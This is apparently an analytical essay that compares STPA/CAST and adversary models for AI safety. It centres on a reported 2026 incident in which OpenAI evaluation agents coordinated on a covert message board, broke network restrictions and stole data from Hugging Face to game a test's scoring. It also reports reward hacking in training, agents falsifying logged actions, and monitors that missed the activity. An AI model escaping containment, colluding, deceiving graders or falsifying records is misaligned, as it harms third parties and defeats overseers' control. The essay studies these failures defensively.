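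*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents they identified ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

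In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected a further check on whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. Many had tasks for which no intended way existed. They hoped that records at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it.

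OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms this, although it describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

The disagreement affects which repair to choose. If agents are trying to find answers, the evaluators can make the answers inaccessible. That would not have stopped these agents, many of which already had the answers. Their behaviour is better evidence for a learned objective such as "get a passing score" than for "find the answer", because an agent that already has the right answer has a reason to continue only if it is trying to get a passing score.

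Even "get a passing score" doesn't explain why some agents ran experiments that helped the others but were likely to make their own task fail. Many of these agents had little of their working budget left, and some had already seen an answer that they expected to disqualify them, so they may have had little to lose. OpenAI suspects another cause, that training agents to collaborate through an official tool taught them to collaborate where they were not supposed to.

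Wijk and colleagues are cautious about their conclusions. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI had also excluded from their investigation the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

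### An attacker with no one behind it

For Hugging Face, an adversary model works well. The intruder first got in using passwords and keys that people had accidentally left in public. It then found previously unknown flaws, obtained more powerful credentials and took some private data. A defender can respond by cancelling exposed credentials and isolating the programs that process users' datasets, and neither measure depends on whether the intruder is a person. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder largely with its own AI-based defences. Hugging Face did not need to know anything about OpenAI's training to do this.

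The adversary model also helps OpenAI with containment, because the company can treat its agents as insiders and limit what the worst of them could reach. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. In an adversary model, this changes the attacker's assumed capabilities.

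The attacker's goal is harder to fill in. "Steal data" describes what happened, but it would lead a defender to expect the intruder to sell or use the data, whereas these agents were trying to get a pass mark. OWASP's Rogue Agents category gives them a label but doesn't explain them. *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, by the threat-modelling firm Shostack + Associates, half-jokingly asks whether a future version of the firm's own list of threats will need an entry for "benchmarkmaxxing". That entry would also label the agents without explaining them.

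The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has examined the incident with a model that divides an AI system into layers. Its analysis distinguishes controls that were claimed but never enforced from controls that were enforced until an agent broke them. OpenAI enforced its network restrictions, so its case is of the second kind. The distinction helps in deciding what to rebuild, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents were trying to break the restrictions.

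### Warnings that did not stop the runs

A CAST analysis has to cover a longer period, because people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem well before July 11. OpenAI's technical report and summary give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to do both |
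| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package service | They took it offline, closed the known routes and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
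| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of the package service's credentials | Responders began to stop the runs that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

The July 5 repair was a reasonable response to an intruder who had used a particular security hole. But OpenAI then restarted the evaluations with agents that had learned to look for holes. The agents were back on the internet about a day later and had a new message board by that afternoon.

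CAST requires an explanation of why the repair seemed sufficient at the time. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or how important it was, although the team in late May and the responders on June 27 had both seen one. OpenAI has since said it needs clearer rules on who must be told about such behaviour and who may stop a run. It is still reviewing how its practices shaped the response, so the published account doesn't fully explain why the information went no further.

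The delay also affected training, because the research model was learning while the first message board existed. OpenAI later examined a training run that contributed to the model and found that agents' attempts to probe the systems around them increased during the run, as did the more serious kinds of forbidden communication. Training rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. Stopping the runs in May might therefore have both prevented a leak and given training less time to reinforce the behaviour.

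The evaluation team also contributed to the loss. No model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The team also let some agents work for much longer than OpenAI's products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the board. Including unsolved tasks and allowing long runs both make sense for a team that wants to know the most a model can do, but together these choices gave persistent agents impossible tasks and no acceptable way to give up.

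The agents' process model was also false, since they expected a check that did not exist. An analyst would normally recommend correcting a controller's false belief, but this makes the controller safer only if its objective is sound. If the evaluators had told the agents how scoring really worked, the agents would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, but only because their cheating would have succeeded at once.

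Most of the delay in stopping the agents came before anyone was alerted. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11. The alert came at 12:03 on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Of these 205 hours, detection took 199, and the decision and action took less than six. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July that rule would have saved only about five hours, so nearly all of the possible improvement lies in earlier detection, which depends on monitoring.

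OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they did not run on these evaluations. These monitors also need reliable records, and the two accounts differ somewhat on whether the records were reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified at least one action in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, in what looked like small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both could be true if the monitors use different records, but anyone who designs the new monitoring should check whether they do.

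| | Adversary model | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | The intruder's access and capabilities; the weak points at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Rewards for cheating in training; impossible tasks; missing monitors; warnings that did not reach the people in charge |
| What it misses | Why the agents attacked, and why they came back after the July 5 repair | Which objective the agents had learned, and why some took risks for others |
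| Measures that follow | Isolate agents from the network and one another; remove exposed credentials; keep testing the defences | Stop rewarding cheating; screen out impossible tasks or reward agents for reporting them; monitor evaluations; decide who can stop a run |
| What OpenAI announced | Stronger sandboxes, stricter network limits and continuous testing by AI attackers | Graders that reward safe stopping; training to distrust unauthorised instructions; monitoring of training and evaluations; rules for escalation |

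OpenAI took measures from both columns, and it needed both. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) cites researchers who doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents. But changing what the agents learn will take time, and Hugging Face needs protection from existing agents now.

One difference concerns the impossible tasks. OpenAI plans to train agents to recognise a broken task and stop, but its published plan includes little about removing such tasks from evaluations beforehand. Screening would not catch every impossible task, since it is hard to prove that a program has no usable flaw, but it would have helped with the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

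Some safeguards also worked without any change to the model. In its own tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI calls related experiments preliminary. If the finding holds up, the decision to leave these safeguards off mattered a great deal. An investigator using CAST would record it as a decision by the evaluation team, while one who attributed everything to a wrong objective would overlook it.

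Neither column explains well where the objective came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to study how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment. CAST gives them a reason to look at training, but the evidence has to come from transcripts, training records and experiments on the model.

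### The problem of hindsight

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Dekker (2017) describes an "old view" of accidents in which investigators must find people's bad judgments and wrong decisions. Coverage of both incidents leans toward this view. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* accuses OpenAI of ignoring its expert testers, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Both descriptions are broadly accurate, but the testers had not mentioned flattery, and the staff who saw a message board in May did not know it would lead to the Hugging Face breach.

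CAST guards against this by requiring a reason for each decision, but it can't remove the advantage of knowing the outcome. An analyst who knows about the message board will draw the package service as a link between agents, while one working in April 2026 from a design in which the agents were isolated could easily have drawn no link.

The similarity between the CAST columns and OpenAI's measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI investigated itself, published the causes it found and chose measures to match. An analysis based on those publications will produce similar measures and can't reveal causes the company overlooked or left out.

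OpenAI's claim about its monitors has a related weakness. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used what it learned from that incident to improve the system's ability to catch this type of behaviour. A fair assessment would test the monitor on different incidents and count its false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, a million runs would produce 100 false alarms, and staff who had investigated them might be slower to act on the next alarm.

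There is a fairly good case that STPA would have found the gap in OpenAI's testing before the GPT-4o update was released. OpenAI already knew about flattery and discouraged it. If an analyst had listed flattery as a hazard, the routine check of what information the release decision needed would have shown that no test measured it. But OpenAI's staff had the same knowledge and still didn't add the test. An STPA can produce hundreds of entries, so listing flattery among them might have changed nothing.

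The Hugging Face incident is less clear. Barrett and colleagues published their framework, which allows for wrong rewards, in December 2025, seven months before the break-in. But the framework leaves out groups of interacting AIs, so an analyst who followed it closely would probably have missed the message board. In 2017, STPA-SafeSec added a mapping of control diagrams onto real equipment, which could have revealed that supposedly separate agents shared a service.

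An STPA in early 2026 could plausibly have found that the reasoning monitors did not cover these evaluations, even if the analyst didn't foresee the message board. The analyst could have started from the obvious constraint that evaluation agents must not act on systems outside the test, then asked who would notice a violation and who could stop the run. The answers are the same whether agents get out alone or together.

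Some people gave warnings beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at an AI company, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that OpenAI had heard warnings about its approach to training. These warnings count for more than anything written after July 2026, but a general warning that monitoring is too slow doesn't identify the evaluation that has no monitor. To show that STPA could have identified it, someone would have to produce an analysis from before the incident that lists this gap, and also show which other gaps it listed that never led to harm.

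## Judging whether the method works

Suppose a consultant gives the retailer an STPA of the refund agent with 300 loss scenarios. The count is weak evidence of thoroughness, because a careless analyst can reach 300 by rewording the same few ideas. The retailer can learn more in an afternoon by checking whether the analysis could have identified an objective the agent learned in training.

The retailer can pick a constraint, such as "the operations team must receive a daily estimate of how many refunds were undue", and trace it back through a scenario and an unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss. If a link is missing, nobody will know later whether it is safe to drop the constraint. The retailer should also trace down from each loss, since its table of tests and monitors had no row for L-3.

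If the diagram leaves out training, the analysis can recommend little beyond tighter limits on the agent. A quick check is whether the diagram includes the role of the person who last changed the agent.

Every command also needs a named owner. The retailer should be suspicious of an entry such as "the pipeline selects the training tickets", because a pipeline can't be held accountable for the choice.

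To check the scenarios, the retailer can cross out each one that begins with a broken part, a programming error or an attacker. If none are left, the consultant has only listed failures under STPA headings. Some of the remaining scenarios should describe people and software that all did their jobs, like the training team that rewarded closed tickets because it believed they meant satisfied customers. For any scenario about a learned objective, the consultant should also specify what evidence would identify the cause, because "the agent's goal differs from the intended one" would pass every other check.

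An analysis can pass all of these checks and still miss the most important hazard. Testing whether people find more hazards with STPA than with another method requires comparing their results.

### Comparisons with older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault tree analysis and with Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways each part could fail. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis. They worked in three groups of seven on the software for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and TCAS, the aircraft collision warning system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system, so that it couldn't reuse what it had learned about a system. For each method, the students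 had two hours of training and then two hours to write down the safety requirements they could find with it.

| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement that anyone reported | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA's lead in the first row and the extra time it took were both statistically significant. The students found all three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

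The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure recall, which normally means the share of all the requirements that could be found. Nobody knew that total, so they divided by the number the three methods produced together. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods found the same requirement, or the researchers counted a shared one once for each method. A group could raise its score by listing more requirements, even unimportant ones. The second row avoids some of this problem, and it shows only a small lead for STPA over FMEA. The results also come from nine group reports, three for each method, not from 21 separate analyses.

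The STPA groups reported about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups, although the study concludes that the older methods seem more efficient because they took less time. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with longer sessions.

A second comparison found a smaller difference between the methods. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns a driver of a coming collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA. Beer, who had 20 years of industry experience, then analysed it with FMEA without seeing Sulaman's results. The two analyses took roughly the same time, and Sulaman found 22 hazards while Beer found 21.

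By their count, both methods found 13 of these hazards, STPA alone found nine and FMEA alone found eight. Their matching table shows 11 that only STPA found, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. On either count, there were 30 different hazards and neither method found all of them. The two methods found similar types of hazard, although STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for signals that arrive late or not at all.

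This result counts against Leveson and Thomas's claim that methods based on STAMP can find everything the older methods find. Sulaman's STPA analysis missed eight hazards, including an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device. Another analyst might have found all eight with STPA. Because only one person applied each method, we can't tell from the study whether the method or the analyst was responsible for the misses.

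Earlier comparisons were more favourable. Sulaman and colleagues describe one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA identified every cause that the traditional methods found and some that they missed. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, the analysts found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses. Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who made such comparisons had helped develop STPA. They may have been biased, or simply better at using it.

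All of these systems had rules that an analyst could read or ask about. The results give some reason to expect STPA to find more software problems than a fault tree, and less reason to prefer it to FMEA. They don't show how well STPA performs when nobody wrote the rule, as with the refund agent.

### Google's pilot

Google has used STPA on a larger scale, for the reliability of its online services. Its pilot took two engineers five months of part-time work, or five months of one person's time if "part-time" meant half their hours. According to Google's published account, quoted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), the defects the engineers identified would probably have allowed the company to prevent at least four major incidents if they had done the analysis beforehand.

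Tim Falzone, who leads reliability teams at Google, and a co-author made that judgement. Falzone is well placed to recognise the defect behind an outage, but he is not an independent judge of the pilot. The claim is that an early analysis would have revealed the defects and that somebody would then have repaired them. The second part doesn't follow from the first, as OpenAI's handling of flattery showed.

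A later article, *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), gives the example of a program that manages quotas, the limits on how much computing each internal service may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the program lowers the quota. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. It delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. The new quota then took effect and caused a significant outage.

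The program had done what its designers intended with the figure it received. Engineers had put much more care into how it calculated quotas than into where its information came from. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report the same imbalance in many systems. The retailer's missing count of undue refunds is a similar case.

Google's later analyses reportedly took "engineer-weeks" each and found hundreds of scenarios, which the company could address before they caused an outage. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. Other engineers who spent the same time without a particular method might also have found hundreds of scenarios, and nobody can tell how many would have led to an outage.

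### The case for system safety in AI

Part of the argument for applying STPA to AI concerns what surrounds a model, such as input filters, output monitors, identity checks, human reviewers and emergency procedures. Mylius argues that these can interact in ways that testing each one separately would not reveal. He cites Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and a 2023 paper by Koessler and Schuett as earlier work making the case for STPA in AI safety, and Khlaaf (2023) as proposing it for behaviour that emerges when subsystems interact.

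This argument applies only partly to learned objectives. Looking at the whole system can lead an analyst to the reward and the training tickets, but finding what the agent has learned from them requires studying the model's internals, which Mylius leaves to other research.

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of an argument that an AI company could use a certain agent safely. He concluded that the method can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. According to Mylius, AI companies in 2025 described finding hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, without any systematic method. He accepts that another systematic approach might find much the same causes as STPA.

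Mylius's evidence supports that modest claim but would not support a stronger one. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so adding to it does not show that its writers would have missed anything in a full analysis. Mylius also studied only the agent in use, not the evaluations before its deployment, so he was not looking for where a wrong objective forms. He recommends that an AI company try STPA on one problem with one or two people, record the resources it takes, and compare the results with what its present methods find.

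### Cost, missing numbers and completeness

Critics say STPA takes too long, especially for a company that releases a new model every few months. Reported times vary widely. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a talk about a team that selects training material on generative AI, describes an analysis that took about 50 hours in total, with three people meeting for roughly an hour a week over four months. The speakers called the result accurate but not exhaustive. Their system was much simpler than one with a model that changes every week.

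Mylius replies that a company can concentrate on the losses it cares about most. The analysts still have to draw the whole control structure, but they pursue only the unsafe control actions that can lead to the chosen loss. If the retailer chose L-2, money owed to customers that they don't get, it would have 11 unsafe control actions to pursue instead of 20, and 44 abstract scenarios instead of 80. This makes the work manageable, but whoever chooses the loss largely decides which harms are examined. A retailer in a hurry is more likely to choose L-1, its own money, and the analysis would again leave out the discouraged customers.

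Another complaint is that STPA assigns no probabilities, so a team with 80 scenarios doesn't know where to start. FMEA does rank its results. Beer scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplied the three scores. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking got 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, the highest score in the analysis. The attacker who pretends to be a measuring device got 5 × 1 × 3 = 15.

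The attacker's score is low only because Beer rated such an attack very unlikely. An attack could become much more likely within a day if someone published instructions. Sulaman and colleagues use this case to warn that the scores can mislead. A learned objective poses a similar problem, because no record of past failures would give its probability. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best guide available where data are scarce and the harm could be severe.

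He is probably right about new kinds of failure, but the retailer has numbers for some of its problems, such as the daily cost of undue refunds, and should use them. A team using STPA can add such figures to its scenarios and work on the most expensive scenarios first.

The hardest objection is that nobody can prove an STPA is complete. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this means only that an analyst who has the right command will consider every way it could go wrong. The retailer filled in every cell of its table and still left out "send reply" and "select training tickets", because neither command was in the drawing. Mylius answers that an unsystematic analysis is worse, since nobody can check what it covers. That is a good reason to use some systematic method, but it doesn't show that a finished analysis has covered enough.

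A team can at least estimate how much it has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two analysts work independently, the same reasoning gives

*total hazards ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.*

For the collision system, this is 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36. The two analysts found 30 between them, so they may both have missed about six. Their matching table gives an estimated total of 38 instead, with eight missed. The estimate is rough. If some hazards are obvious, both analysts will find them, and the true total will be higher than the estimate. If each method is good at finding different hazards, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high. The estimate also leaves out hazards that neither analyst could have recognised.

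### When two analysts disagree

Mylius answers the charge of subjectivity the same way he answers on probabilities, by saying that expert judgement may be the best there is. But two experts can both use good judgement and produce different analyses. Sulaman and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider it highly likely that analysts who start with the same information will get different results.

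Much of the difference probably comes from how people draw the control structure. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Google reports that engineers found it very hard to learn to draw a useful one in a two-day workshop. A major difficulty was choosing how much detail to put into each controller, because too much makes the diagram hard to follow and too little hides important commands.

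Suppose one analyst at the retailer draws a single arrow from the agent to the customer's ticket and labels it "handles ticket". Another draws separate arrows for refunds, replies and closing. Both drawings are accurate, but only the second analyst will consider how a reply could do harm. The first may fill in the table perfectly without noticing that harmful replies are missing from it.

The retailer can reduce this risk with little extra work by having two people draw the control structure separately and compare their drawings before starting on the unsafe control actions. Where the drawings differ, the two should check whether the extra arrow is a real command. The comparison won't reveal an omission they both make, which could easily happen if they are on the same team, so one of them should come from outside it.

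### Having a language model do the analysis

Much of STPA consists of asking the same few questions about each command, which is tedious for people and well suited to a language model. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system that adjusts customers' electricity use to match supply. They compared the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified with those in analyses that human experts had already published. They also varied how often ChatGPT and experts exchanged information and whether the information went one way or both.

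ChatGPT was not reliable enough to do the analysis alone. More exchanges between ChatGPT and the experts could produce better results than experts working alone. Neither more detail about the system nor general advice on writing prompts made a statistically significant difference. Prompts designed for STPA made the answers more relevant, but ChatGPT then tended to be more cautious and cover less.

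Qi and colleagues stopped at unsafe control actions, as the published analysis of the brake had. So they didn't test whether ChatGPT could write the loss scenarios, the step where an analyst has to explain a learned objective. Current models are also far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, so its omissions are weak evidence of what a model would miss now.

Their account of where a language model should help is more durable. They expect it to be most useful for risks that are well known in general but that a particular analyst has forgotten. For example, a model could remind the refund team about prompt injection. They leave risks that are new or specific to one system to human analysts. A model without access to the retailer's tickets would have no basis for reporting that nearly all of that month's undue claims concerned electronics.

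By 2026 researchers were using language models for later steps as well. Carlucci and colleagues used them to draft loss scenarios, and the SAMD tool used them to write attacks. Producing scenarios now takes little effort, so most of the work is in deciding which ones are right. Mylius expects STPA's small, traceable steps to make this easier, because a reviewer can examine each link separately. He also cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who advise treating safety arguments written by language models as experimental until research shows they are valid.

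The retailer should be especially careful if the analyst and the refund agent run on the same model. If that model tends to classify discouraging replies as polite and helpful, the agent may send them and the analyst may fail to list them. A human analyst, or one that runs on another company's model, would be less likely to have the same fault.

### An experiment on learned objectives

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, and Sulaman and colleagues, compared STPA with older safety methods. Mylius treated STPA and threat modeling as complementary, taking his hazards from a threat model and suggesting that STPA's results could improve it. None of them compared STPA with an adversary model on a system that had learned a wrong objective, so we can't tell from their results which approach handles that case better.

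Researchers could test this directly by building a simulated shop with several versions of the refund agent. Some would have the wrong reward, some a correct reward but lopsided training tickets, some sound training but a tendency to obey hidden instructions, and some an ordinary fault such as wrong dates in the order records. Planting a wrong objective is possible, since Mishra and colleagues did it by teaching models to choose option A. The researchers would first run each agent to confirm that it had the intended fault.

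They would then assign teams of analysts at random to STPA, an adversary model or free discussion. Every team would get the same documents and the same number of hours, and none could run the agent. The teams with an adversary model should be allowed to treat the agent as an insider, since STPA would too easily outperform a list of outside attackers. The discussion groups would show whether either method is better than thinking about the problem for the same amount of time without one.

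Judges would score each team's diagnosis without knowing which method the team had used. A team would get credit only if it identified the planted fault precisely enough to choose the right repair, so "the agent may be misaligned" would earn nothing. Each team would also choose five defences. The researchers would install them in the simulated shop, retrain the agent for ten simulated weeks, and add up the undue refunds and the valid claims left unpaid. Retraining is essential because an agent that never changes can't learn to get around a check. Finally, the researchers would count the wrong or irrelevant entries in each analysis, because reviewers would have to read those too.

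The experiment would need many more teams than the earlier studies had. If 70% of STPA teams and 40% of adversary-model teams would identify the fault, the researchers would need about 42 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With ten teams per method, they would miss it about three times out of four. Giving each team several agents to analyse would save money, but a team's results would not be independent of one another.

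If the reasoning about the refund agent is right, the STPA teams should trace undue refunds to the reward or the tickets more often, and the adversary-model teams should choose checks that remain more effective under retraining. If the adversary-model teams diagnosed the fault just as often, the main argument for using STPA on learned objectives would be much weaker.

Researchers can only plant faults they have thought of. They could partly make up for this by including a few agents that had only ordinary training on real tickets. The teams would hand in their predictions before anyone had tested what those agents had learned.
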